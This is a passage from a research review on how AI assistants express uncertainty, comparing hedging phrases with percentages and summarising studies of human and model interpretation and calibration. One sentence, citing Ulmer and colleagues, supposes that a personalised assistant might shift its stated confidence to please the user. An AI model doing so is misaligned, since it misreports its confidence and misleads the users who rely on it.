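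Gu and colleagues argue that responding to a phrase's direction is partly rational. The wording may contain extra information because, as Juanchich and Sirota note, a speaker's choice of phrase can reveal how certain they were before. "There is now some chance" suggests that the probability has risen, while "it is now doubtful" suggests that it has fallen. If an estimate of 30% already reflects all the evidence, this history should not affect the decision, but it can matter when the listener has another source of information.

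Suppose two advisers with separate evidence both put the chance of an event at 30%. Their combined evidence raises the chance to about 78% if each started from 5%, but lowers it to about 16% if each started from 50%. Teigen (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, found that the direction of a phrase also affects how people combine forecasts. When two advisers both called an event "rather likely", some listeners concluded that it was "quite likely". Which way such shifts went depended on the direction of the phrases, not on whether the probability was high or low. Two assistants trained on much the same text may not have separate evidence, and if they don't, their agreement should hardly change the estimate. A model may also have picked up "there is a chance" as a habit of style, in which case the phrase is not evidence of an earlier estimate.

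### Human norms for machine doubt

Ulmer and colleagues argue that language models should express uncertainty more like people do, which they call anthropomimetic (human-imitating) uncertainty. They expect users to treat chatbots as somewhat human anyway, and want to reduce the risks of that rather than make chatbots seem more human. They propose that an assistant use its phrases consistently, adapt them to the listener and explain its doubts. Current research is far from this, as models blended expressions of uncertainty naturally into their answers in only 19% of the work they surveyed.

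Models can be inconsistent in how they express uncertainty, depending on the role a prompt gives them. One experiment put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which newer models have since overtaken. The prompts cast the models in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. In a neutral setting, most models expressed no uncertainty or used only words or only numbers. When cast as a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers.

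People also hedge more when speaking to someone of higher status, so the models may already have been following human norms too closely in this respect. Ulmer and colleagues therefore need models to imitate people selectively, copying how consistently each person uses their own phrases but not the deference.

People interpret "probably" differently, but an assistant that had learned how each user reads it could choose phrases that give them all the same estimate. Ulmer and colleagues suggest learning from users' feedback and taking account of what they already know. But a percentage requires much less of this learning. Ulmer and colleagues also cite evidence that a user's own uncertainty influences the model's, so a personalised assistant might change its confidence to please the user instead of changing only its wording. And phrases that work in English may not work in other languages, for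 which researchers have hardly any data on how people interpret expressions of uncertainty.

A more basic worry is that when an assistant expresses doubt as a person would, users may think it knows itself as a person does. A person who says "I'm not sure" has often tried to remember something and noticed that they were struggling. A user may assume that an assistant has done the same, and that it must know any answer it gives without a hedge. Ulmer and colleagues recognise part of this risk, noting that people's usual defences against unreliable speakers work less well with a chatbot because users cannot see how it reached its answer and often lack the knowledge to judge the answer.

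A percentage, as in "I am 80% sure", also suggests a speaker who has examined its own knowledge, and Ulmer and colleagues warn that users may think a model's numbers are better grounded than they are. Part of the effect may come from the first person. Kim, Liao and colleagues examined how it influences reliance in a 2024 experiment on phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". An assistant can avoid the first person by describing the evidence, as in "Sources disagree about the date". Such a statement does not describe the assistant's state of mind, but the user can check whether it is true.

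## The case for giving both, and the view that form is secondary

An assistant can give both a phrase and a percentage. It could reply that the Suez Canal "very likely (about 85%)" opened in 1869. The number would specify what "very likely" means, and people who dislike numbers could still go by the words. Researchers have tested this combination on statements about climate, security, natural hazards and medicine, but none of the experiments below that tested it used chatbot answers.

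A fourth position is that matching an assistant's words or numbers to its accuracy is not enough, because how much people rely on it also depends on its manner, the subject and how confident it usually sounds. The evidence comes from phrases that language models produce, but it does not compare them with percentages.

### Numbers beside the phrase

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gives each of its probability phrases a numeric range. "Very likely" means more than 90%, and "unlikely" means less than 33%. Its reports list these ranges in a table. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarises a large experiment, published with three colleagues in 2014, on whether the ranges work better in the same sentence as the phrase than in a separate table.

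The researchers surveyed people in 24 countries and 17 languages and collected almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports, such as one about heatwaves becoming more frequent, and estimated the probability that the authors meant. One group could open the table of probability ranges through a link, while the other saw the range in every sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

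*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that an average of 27% of estimates in the table group agreed with the IPCC's definitions, compared with 40% in the group that saw the ranges. Agreement rose most for the extreme phrases, from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely". Interpretations also became more alike across languages.

Even so, most estimates fell outside the range printed in the sentence. The definitions may partly explain this. "Likely" means more than 66% with no upper limit, so it includes everything that counts as "very likely", which few readers would guess. Some participants may also have answered according to their own views on climate change.

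Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the American intelligence agencies' phrases, whose ranges do not overlap. They recruited 924 people, just over half of them in Australia, and showed them eight statements from intelligence reports in one of four formats. Participants gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of what the authors meant. To measure agreement, the researchers divided the overlap between a participant's range and the official one by the total span of the two. The official range for "very unlikely" is 5 to 20%, so a reader who took it to mean 1 to 15% would have an overlap of 10 points in a total span of 19, and score 53%.

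| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase only | 32% | 59% |
| Phrase, with a link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Phrase, with the range shown on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Phrase, with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the participants who had to click or hover to see a range ever did so. Among those who did, overlap was 44% for the table and 49% for the mouse-over, well below the result for brackets, though on average they looked up only some of the eight phrases. If a developer defines an assistant's phrases on a help page, most users will probably miss the definitions.

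These results are less impressive as evidence of understanding, because someone who reads "very unlikely (5–20%)" and is asked what "very unlikely" means there can copy the answer from the sentence. The experiments show that people notice and use a number they are given, but not that it improves their decisions.

The combination has also worked in practice. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that spent eight years adding numbers to its phrases, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Analysts resisted at first, partly because they feared percentages would look like scientific measurements. They then got used to the numbers and gave more attention to their judgements of probability.

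### Whether the phrase adds anything

Neither experiment included a group that saw only numbers, so the benefit could have come entirely from the number. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, added that group. They showed 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States a fictional intelligence forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. The forecast used a phrase ("likely"), a numeric range (60 to 90%), or the phrase followed by the range.

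When participants saw only the phrase, 40% of their best estimates fell inside the official range. The figure rose to 69% when they saw the number, with or without the phrase. Participants who saw only phrases gave median estimates of about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", although they had just seen a table of the phrases.

Adding a phrase to a number can make the number harder to interpret. Mandel and Irwin describe a 2016 study by Knapp and colleagues on the side effects of a cancer treatment. Some people read that an effect was "common" and affected up to 1 in 10 patients, and others read only the number. Both groups overestimated the risk, but those who saw the word overestimated it by far more.

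The order of the two forms may also matter. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *Understanding ‘Unlikely (20% Likelihood)’ or ‘20% Likelihood (Unlikely)’ Outcomes*, showed people a range of possible outcomes and asked them to name one that was "unlikely". If lava from a volcano has always stopped within 5 kilometres, for example, many people choose a distance it has never reached, such as 6 kilometres. In four experiments, Jenkins and colleagues observed this preference for extreme outcomes with phrases alone and with a phrase followed by a number. They did not report it for a number followed by a phrase. This suggests that an assistant using both should say "about 20%, so unlikely" rather than "unlikely (about 20%)".

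However, a study with the same task, *‘Unlikely’ Outcomes Might Never Occur, But What About ‘Unlikely (20% Chance)’ Outcomes?*, found that combining a phrase with a number led to more accurate estimates than numbers alone, despite the same preference for extreme outcomes. From this evidence, it is unclear whether adding a phrase to a number helps or harms understanding.

The phrase may also affect how people judge the speaker after a mistake. Jenkins, Harris and Lark found in *When unlikely outcomes occur* (2018) that when an "unlikely" event happened, forecasters who had used numbers alone lost less credibility than those who had used phrases or both. Collins and Mandel reproduced the advantage of numbers over words for low-probability forecasts that turned out wrong. The advantage reversed when such forecasts turned out right and disappeared for high-probability forecasts.

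"Likely (about 70%)" gives an estimate for a particular claim, while the range in "likely (60–90%)" defines the word and would be the same for every answer that the assistant called likely. Mandel and Irwin warn that readers may mistake such a range for an estimate of the particular event. Budescu suggests letting authors narrow the range when their evidence allows, as in "Likely (65%–75%)", which would make it informative about the individual claim.

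The remaining case for the phrase is mostly convenience. Budescu argues that giving both suits readers with different preferences, and the phrase saves those who want only a rough idea from interpreting a percentage. Tests of whether people recover the intended number cannot measure that benefit.

### Fitting phrases to the reader

Another way to reduce misunderstanding is to change the definitions to match how people already use the phrases. Budescu and three colleagues did this for the IPCC's terms. They set new boundaries between four phrases based on how American participants understood them, then checked these against the answers of Australian and British participants. About 40% of interpretations agreed with the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. That improvement is about as large as the one from adding numbers to the sentence, but part of it arises because wider ranges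 are easier to match. The IPCC's range for "very likely" is much narrower than most people's, and a wider definition gives the reader less information about the probability.

A scale for a whole population still misses readers who differ from the average, so the kind of personalised assistant that Ulmer and colleagues discuss would need a separate scale for each user. It could ask for the lowest, best and highest probability that the user associates with each phrase, as Wintle and colleagues did to build a scale for the public. Each set of three numbers gives a triangular "membership function". The phrase's fit is 1 at the best estimate and falls in a straight line to 0 at the lowest and highest. For a probability $p$ between the best estimate $b$ and the highest $h$, for example, the fit is

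$$\mu(p) = \frac{h-p}{h-b}.$$

Suppose an answer is 80% likely to be right, and two users have given these meanings:

| User | Phrase | Lowest | Best | Highest | Fit at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | likely | 60% | 75% | 90% | 0.67 |
| Anna | very likely | 75% | 90% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Ben | likely | 50% | 60% | 75% | 0 |
| Ben | very likely | 65% | 80% | 95% | 1 |

The assistant should say "likely" to Anna and "very likely" to Ben. But if Anna forwards her answer to Ben, he will think it less reliable than it is.

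Collecting the scale also takes effort, since seven phrases would require 21 answers from each user, and those answers might change. Mandel and Irwin cite evidence that people translate the same phrases into numbers inconsistently, even within a short session. In their own experiment, 11% of people who saw only phrases put both the lowest and highest possible meanings at about 50%. Mandel and Irwin suspect that these people could not translate the phrase into a number, in which case a personal scale would not help them.

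Building the scale into the model also requires training. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* used one average scale for everyone. Preparing the training data took 15 hours, and training each model took about 2.5 hours on a high-end processor. Accuracy on three sets of questions fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points after training for the one model whose accuracy the paper reports. Repeating the training for each user would be impractical. A developer could instead keep one model and have separate software choose the phrase from a confidence score.

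### What else moves reliance

In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers who only check whether confidence matches accuracy miss half of the problem, because the same statement can lead to different behaviour in different settings. To study this, they had people play a trivia game with an AI assistant. The assistant's phrases came from nine models that are now well out of date, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, but the players' reactions are still informative because newer assistants can use the same phrases.

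Players saw a question and the opening of a reply, such as "I'm certain it's…", but not the answer. They could rely on the assistant or say that they would look the answer up later. If they relied on the assistant, they gained points when it was right and lost points when it was wrong. If they chose to look the answer up, they scored nothing. The points did not affect their pay. Each of the three experiments had 50 participants.

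One experiment added greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" to half of an assistant's replies. Ratings of its warmth rose by about a third, but reliance rose by only 1.7 percentage points on average. The paper also reports a 30% difference in reliance between people who saw the assistant as more competent and those who saw it as less competent. That difference is a correlation, so it does not show that making an assistant seem competent, through a greeting or any other change, would have such a large effect.

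Another experiment varied how confident the assistant sounded overall. Both versions used moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's…" for 20 of the 30 questions. For the remaining ten, one version used highly confident phrases and the other used uncertain ones. People relied on the moderate phrases about 5 percentage points more often when they came from the less confident assistant, apparently because the phrases sounded strong by comparison. But they rated that assistant less competent (2.45 out of 5, compared with 3.35 for the more confident one), and fewer wanted to work with it again (40%, compared with 74%).

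The last experiment compared five subjects. The table shows how often people relied on the assistant.

| Phrase | Mathematics | Algebra | Philosophy | Religion | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 90% | 87% | 89% | 84% | 83% |
| Moderate | 59% | 60% | 53% | 51% | 50% |
| Uncertain | 15% | 12% | 6% | 7% | 7% |

Participants relied more on moderate and uncertain phrases in the two mathematical subjects. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people may think of computers as good at calculation, which was not a safe assumption about the language models of the time.

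These differences are much smaller than the effect of the phrase itself. Changing the subject moved reliance by about 10 percentage points at most, while replacing an uncertain phrase with a highly confident one moved it by more than 70. Players in the game could not see the answers, which may have exaggerated the phrase's influence. It also meant that the experiments could not measure whether people relied on right answers and rejected wrong ones.

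*REL-A.I.* supports the claim that calibration is not enough, but it doesn't show that the choice between words and numbers is unimportant. A "70%" might also seem stronger from an assistant that usually says "50%", or the fixed scale might keep people from making that comparison. Other evidence suggests that some problems affect both forms. Zhou and colleagues cite two studies, one with numbers and one with words, in which people who had used an overconfident assistant kept making poor decisions about when to rely on it, even after its confidence became accurate.

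### Where the four positions disagree

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much precision is worth in a casual conversation. The rest depends on five factual questions:

- Do readers understand a confidence statement as the assistant's developer intends? The case for percentages, alone or in brackets, is strongest if people read "probably" very differently but largely agree about "85%".
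- How well does the assistant's confidence track whether its answers are right? If it does so badly, changing the form cannot supply the missing information, and developers should improve the confidence score first.
- Does either form help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and do they then rely on the right ones? Supporters of percentages expect exact numbers to improve these decisions. Zhou and colleagues' argument implies that the subject and the assistant's past behaviour could undo some of that benefit.
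- Does the form change how much people trust the assistant? Supporters of words expect natural language to help, while the research on failed forecasts gives numbers an advantage in some cases. Warren and colleagues found only small differences between formats in their experiment with 5,151 people.
- Does a precise number make a poorly founded estimate more convincing? If "83%" misleads people more than "very likely" does, an assistant with unreliable confidence should use words or a wide range. If it does not, false precision is still inaccurate, but it is a weaker reason to avoid percentages.

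## What readers and models mean by "probably" and by "85%"

Two people who read "likely" may interpret it as probabilities 30 percentage points apart. "85%" leaves much less doubt about the size of the probability, but users disagree about what it is a percentage of. When asked what probability a phrase means, language models give numbers similar to an average person's, though they don't necessarily use the phrases that way in their own answers.

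The studies of phrases below asked people or models to translate words into numbers, or numbers into words. The evidence on percentages comes from eight interviews about chatbot designs. None of the studies below compared how readers understood the same chat answer with a phrase and with a matching number.

### How people read the phrases

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled people's average readings of 115 phrases from three studies (published in 1967, 1982 and 2009) and a 2022 meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues. The list includes "probable" but not "probably". These are six of the most common phrases:

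| Phrase | Average reading | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 85% | 1,079 |
| Probable | 68% | 2,311 |
| Likely | 66% | 2,227 |
| Possible | 46% | 2,663 |
| Unlikely | 20% | 1,752 |
| Very unlikely | 12% | 1,304 |

Average readings of the same phrase are fairly similar across studies. "Likely" averaged 72% in the 1967 study and 69% in Bodenberger and Thommes's lottery experiment. Individual readings vary much more. In the 1982 study, the middle half of readings of "likely" ran from 55% to 85%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) cites decades of research that also found this variation, including a 1985 study by Budescu and Wallsten, and adds that readings also depend on context, expertise and prior beliefs.

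Small differences between the averages mean little, because different people rated different phrases, sometimes on different scales. In the full list, "quite probable" has a lower average than "probable" (60% against 68%), and "absolutely certain" a lower one than "certain" (92% against 96%).

Readers also give opposite phrases probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 85%. If an assistant said that an answer was "unlikely to be right", an average reader would put its chance of being right at about 20%. If the assistant said instead that the answer was "likely to be wrong", the same reader would put the chance of an error at 66%, which leaves 34% for being right. A developer who converts scores into phrases therefore has to decide whether the phrases describe success or failure, and apply that choice consistently.

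### Why "possible" varies most

Petridis and colleagues compare models with a 1990 synthesis by Mosteller and Youtz, which combined 20 studies of 52 expressions of probability. People broadly agreed about most of them, but their readings of "possible" fell into two groups, one near zero and one near 50%. This is probably because the word strictly rules out only impossibility. Someone who takes it literally may think of a remote chance, while someone who hears "it might or might not happen" may say 50%.

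An average hides this split. In the 1990 synthesis, the average for "possible" was about 37%, which falls between the two groups and may be a number few people had in mind. The average can also change when neither reading does. If one group always said 5% and the other always said 50%, the average would be 37% with 71% of people in the higher group, and 46% with 91% in it. Adding a word can clarify which reading the speaker intends. In Duan and colleagues' list, "barely possible" averages 13% and "reasonably possible" averages 50%.

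### Hedges in whole sentences

Assistants often hedge in longer phrases than these. Duan and colleagues' list includes some, such as "I know it's" (90%), "I think it's" (63%) and "I could be wrong, but I think it's" (53%). Each figure is based on only 96 ratings. They appear to come from the 2009 study, whose seven-point scale Duan and colleagues rescaled to 0–100%. That may be why "don't know" has a value of 43%, close to the middle of the scale, although someone who says it may not have given an answer.

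Tao and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, write replies in complete sentences at five levels of confidence. They then paid online workers to rate the confidence of 10,000 of these replies from 0 to 100. The instructions said to give 0 to a reply that declined to answer, but some workers gave 100. Tao and colleagues treated this as carelessness, though the workers may have read "confidence" differently, since a speaker can be completely sure of not knowing.

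To clean the data, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of ratings at each level from the workers who had followed this instruction, then kept only ratings within one standard deviation of that mean. This left 12,762 of 50,000 ratings, or about 26%. If everyone had rated the sentences as those workers did, roughly two-thirds would normally have remained. Inattention probably explains much of the shortfall, but the filter also removed ratings from attentive people who understood a hedge differently. The remaining ratings therefore make readers seem to agree more than they do.

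### How models read the phrases

The number a model gives when asked what a phrase like "probable" means matters when the model summarises a report that uses the phrase or converts another model's hedges into scores. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) found that such phrases barely influenced two early language models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, until further training taught them the meanings.

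Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave for 17 phrases with those from an earlier survey of 123 people. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of the phrases, and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median differed from people's by 15 percentage points for "likely" and by 10 for "probable" and "unlikely", but was the same for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even".

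The study also found that switching the prompts from English to Chinese moved the median reading of "we doubt" by 65 points in GPT-3.5 and 40 in GPT-4. This may be because a common Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect", so a translation can turn a statement of disbelief into one of belief. Both models are now obsolete, but developers may still need to check for differences between languages.

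Petridis and colleagues tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 phrases. They asked each model ten times what probability each phrase expressed. On average, the models put the phrases in the same order as people did and gave almost the same probabilities for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%.

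Most of the models' other readings were slightly too high. Their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96%, compared with 85% for people in the 1990 synthesis, so the models read the two phrases about 5 points higher on average. The models may inflate negative phrases slightly more than positive ones, but Petridis and colleagues call the evidence for this suggestive. They warn that an assistant that calls a side effect "unlikely" could falsely reassure a patient, for example if it meant 25% and the patient understood 20%. But readers differ from one another by much more than 5 points. The warning also assumes that models choose phrases the same way they read them.

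The comparison has other weaknesses. The human data are more than 30 years old, so people's readings may have changed. The models were given each phrase in isolation, with a single wording of the question. With a second prompt that included a request for an explanation, most models' answers varied less, but several newer models became less consistent about "possible". Two smaller models sometimes misunderstood the task. GPT-5.4-nano gave "impossible" a probability of 50% in some trials and 90% in at least one, and gpt-oss-20b once gave "almost certain" 1% because it was estimating how often the text of the prompt would occur.

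Whole sentences may be harder. When Tao and colleagues asked GPT-5 to score the confidence of sentences that people had rated, its typical error against the average human rating was about 14 points, compared with about 7 for a much smaller model trained on human ratings. The human averages come from the filtered ratings, so these errors do not show how far either model would be from an individual reader.

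### When a model's own beliefs interfere

An uncertainty phrase should keep its meaning whether or not the listener agrees with the speaker. If Sonia says rain is "unlikely", a listener who can see storm clouds should still be able to report how likely Sonia thinks it is. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can do this.

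They first asked 94 people to interpret 14 phrases in sentences like "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets". Nobody could know whether such statements were true, so participants had little to go on except the phrase. Each person saw every phrase twice and rated the speaker's belief from 0 to 100 in multiples of five. The researchers then asked ten models similar questions and scored each response by the share of people who had given the same number. If 30% of people read "likely" as 70%, a model that answered 70 would score 0.30, so the most common human answer scored highest. By this measure, seven of the ten models gave broadly human-like readings.

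The researchers then used general-knowledge statements that were plainly true or false, such as one about the capital of Peru. The models now assigned different numbers to the same phrase depending on whether the statement was true. Petridis and colleagues summarise this as the models giving higher numbers for statements they believed. People's own knowledge also affected the numbers they gave, but much less.

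The paper illustrates the problem with two headlines that ChatGPT wrote in June 2024. Each was for a passage about scientists who thought a conclusion was "probable" after a year-long study. When the conclusion was that human activity is the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. When the conclusion was that early vaccination increases the chance of autism, ChatGPT wrote that the study "suggests" a "possible link". The weaker headline is less likely to spread a false claim, but readers can't tell from either one how confident the scientists were. An assistant could avoid the problem by quoting the original phrase and giving its own assessment separately.

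### Which phrase a model chooses

A model that interprets "likely" as 70% may not use "likely" to describe a probability of 70%. Petridis and colleagues tested whether the two match by giving models a random number from 0 to 100, asking for a phrase to describe it, and then asking in a separate request what number the phrase meant. The difference between the two numbers is the round-trip error.

Some error is unavoidable because a model uses a limited number of phrases. Suppose its phrases correspond to only $k$ numbers, evenly spaced, so that each covers a range $100/k$ points wide. A random number in such a range is on average a quarter of the width from the middle, which makes the smallest possible average error

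$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{100}{k} = \frac{25}{k}.$$

GPT-5.4 returned nine different numbers, so its average error could not have been lower than 2.8 points, and it was actually 5.0. The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.0 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Four small models had average errors of 26 to 28 points, worse than the 25 they would have had by answering "50" every time.

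The same formula gives an average loss of only about 3.6 points if people use seven evenly spaced phrases whose meanings everyone knows. Disagreement about what the phrases mean is therefore a much larger problem than having too few of them.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested how models choose phrases in a more realistic setting. Nine models received 100 probability estimates from an imaginary forecasting program, for events such as a flood or a patient's cancer. The models summarised each estimate with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The researchers then compared each choice with the midpoint of the range experts assign to that phrase.

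GPT-5.4 always used the same phrase for the same forecast, and its average error was 8 points. Most of the other models had average errors of 24 to 41 points, about the error of calling an even chance "likely". All nine models tended to overstate the probability, though GPT-5.4 did so by only 1 point on average. Most of the weaker models were small, so their results are weak evidence about the large models behind popular assistants. Stating the most likely probability in the prompt did not help, which suggests that the models had trouble choosing the words rather than summarising the numbers.

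The models did worse at describing how much the 100 estimates varied, using phrases from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". Scores from 0 to 1 measured whether the models used more certain phrases for more certain forecasts, with a penalty for phrases they never used. No model scored above 0.40 on the main version of this test, and most kept to "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain".

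Part of this failure comes from the test. The standard deviation of the forecasts was never more than about 7 percentage points, so "completely uncertain" didn't accurately describe any of them, yet a model lost marks for leaving the phrase out. With a different measure of how much the estimates varied, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57. Even so, an assistant that describes a forecast as "somewhat uncertain" tells the user very little, because the phrase has no agreed numerical meaning.

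### How often a model is right when it uses a phrase

In these tests the researchers supplied the probability. In a chat, the assistant has to estimate how likely its own answer is to be correct, and the phrase it chooses may not match how often it is right. A model could interpret "very likely" as 85% and correctly use it for a forecast of 85%, but still be right only 60% of the time when it uses "very likely" for its own answers.

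Duan and colleagues told GPT-4o to include confidence phrases from their list in its answers, then assigned each phrase the percentage that best predicted whether the answers were right. For science questions, they assigned 68% to "almost certain", while people read it as 92% on average. They assigned 36% to "very likely", which people read as 85%, and zero to "likely".

Duan and colleagues present these numbers as the confidence that GPT-4o expresses with each phrase, but the numbers measure neither how the model interprets the phrases nor how often it was right when it used them. If an answer contained several phrases, the method averaged their numbers, so each phrase's number depended on which other phrases appeared with it. The method also pulled the numbers for similarly worded phrases closer together, and it learned from only 300 questions in each set. A value of zero for "likely" therefore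 does not mean that every such answer was wrong. A plain count, such as 30 right answers out of 40 marked "very likely", would be easier to interpret. The results do suggest that developers should not use a table of how people interpret these phrases to estimate the probability that a model's answer is right.

### What "85%" can mean

Numbers avoid disagreement about how large a probability is meant, but they introduce another disagreement. In March 2025 Warren and colleagues held hour-long interviews with eight people in the United States, aged 16 to 29, who used AI tools at least weekly. Participants saw designs for a chatbot that answered a question about a medicine's side effects and showed its confidence as a label, a percentage or a sentence.

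All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, and most preferred percentages to "high" and "low" because they seemed more exact. But they did not agree on what the percentage measured. Suppose a reply about side effects contains 20 separate claims and cites one source. The three readings that came up in the interviews have different consequences:

| What the user takes 85% to be | What it implies about the reply | What the user might check |
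|---|---|---|
| The chance that the reply is right | There is a 15% chance of a mistake | The whole reply, if a mistake would be costly |
| The share of the reply that is right | Three claims are wrong | Every claim, to find the wrong ones |
| The share of the reply based on the source | Three claims come from elsewhere | Those three claims, and whether the source is reliable |

The first two readings hardly differ in practice when the answer is a single fact, such as the year the Suez Canal opened, but they lead to very different expectations for a long reply. A developer could also calculate confidence for each claim separately. If each of the 20 claims independently had an 85% chance of being right, the whole reply would have only about a 4% chance of being free of mistakes.

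One participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Warren and colleagues point out that someone who reads "85% confident" this way will probably check too little. Other participants instead used the confidence statement to decide how much research to do themselves.

Some participants found percentages vague because nothing explained how the chatbot had calculated them. Several changed their interpretation during the interview, so they may not have had a fixed one beforehand, and the interviewer's questions may have prompted new ones. Interviews with eight young people about one medical example can show that these interpretations exist, but not how common they are.

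Verbal confidence statements have the same ambiguity. "This is probably right" could refer to the whole reply, to most of it, or to how well it matches a source. A percentage therefore clarifies the size of the probability but not what it refers to.

### What a definition on the screen could settle

A short definition could remove most of the confusion about what the percentage measures. For example, a chatbot could display "85%: about 85 of every 100 replies with this score contained no mistakes". From this, the user can see that the number refers to whole replies, measures accuracy rather than agreement with a source, and comes from past results rather than a check of this reply. Warren and colleagues recommend explaining what a confidence score represents and what it is based on, but did not test whether a definition changes how people understand the score.

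The definition has to appear alongside the number, since most participants in Wintle and colleagues' experiment never opened definitions that required a click. The definition of a phrase also has to state how large the probability is, which in practice means putting a number beside the words. "Possible" is probably best left out of any scale of defined phrases, because people already understand it in two very different ways.

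One interview participant suggested marking the parts of a reply where the chatbot's confidence was lower. For long replies, this could work better than a definition because it would show users where to look for mistakes as well as how likely they were. It would require a separate confidence score for each part.

A definition without records to support it makes a doubtful number look well tested. A definition also doesn't cover hedges the model adds in its own text. If a reply marked 85% begins "I think it's", the user receives two confidence statements: 85% and a phrase that people rate at about 63%.

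## How well a model's numbers and hedges track its correctness

When researchers ask a strong model for both a percentage and a hedge, the two usually separate right answers from wrong ones about equally well. Hedges that models add without being asked do this much less well. The tests below score what models write, without showing it to readers. Some compare percentages and hedges on the same questions, and others cover only one.

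### Early results

Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that the confidence a chat model states can be better calibrated than its token probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that models still overstate their confidence when a prompt simply asks for it. Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that stated percentages bunched at high round values. This limits how well the percentages distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because both often get the same number.

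*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Dharshan Kumaran, 2026) reports an extreme case of overconfidence. Four models answered science and technology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, and gave their confidence as a percentage. They had to answer without reasoning first, and none got more than half of the questions right. Google's Gemma 4 31B still gave a confidence of 100% for more than 98% of its answers.

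### Percentages and requested hedges

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared numeric and verbal confidence in 80 models, also on MMLU-Pro. They used a single prompt to request a short explanation, an answer, a confidence percentage, and hedges wherever the model was uncertain, so the percentage and the hedges described the same answer. They then deleted the percentage and had another model, Llama 4 Maverick, score how certain the rest of the reply sounded, from 0 to 1.

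On average, the hedges beat the percentages and token probabilities by roughly 10% on both ECE and AUC. The results for individual models are less one-sided:

| Model | Right answers | ECE, percentages | ECE, hedges | AUC, percentages | AUC, hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 85% | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Grok 3 | 77% | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
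| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25% | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.76 |

Among models that got at least 75% of the questions right, percentages had the higher AUC more often than hedges did, usually by less than 0.02. The hedges' large advantage came from weak models and may have little to do with hedging. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty. The judge tended to score such replies as very uncertain, and many were wrong, which explains part of the high AUC.

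The judge may also have made stronger models' hedges seem to track correctness better than they did. It was given the question and the explanation, and it could answer 79% of the questions itself. It was told to score only how certain the reply sounded, but Belem and colleagues found that a model's own beliefs change how it interprets uncertainty phrases. If the judge gave lower scores to replies it assessed as wrong, the scores partly reflected its own ability to answer the questions. The researchers tested the judge on statements nobody could check, such as whether someone's boss owns a blue car, so the test could not reveal this problem.

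Reasoning before answering improved the calibration of both percentages and hedges. For Qwen3-32B, ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.10 for percentages and from 0.22 to 0.09 for hedges. But accuracy also rose, from 70% to 84%, which would close most of the gap between confidence and accuracy in an overconfident model even if its confidence stayed the same. If Qwen3-32B's percentages were too high at every level, they averaged about 93% without reasoning and 94% with it. A newer model can also look better calibrated because it gets more questions right, but it loses that advantage when the questions get harder.

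Token probabilities had the lowest average AUC in this study, although they were better calibrated on average than the percentages. The researchers averaged them over the whole reply, which put them at a disadvantage because the score then also depended on how predictable the explanation's wording was. Kumaran used only the probabilities of the answer options, rescaled using separate questions. In models that answered without reasoning, these probabilities had AUCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for percentages.

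### Questions without answer options

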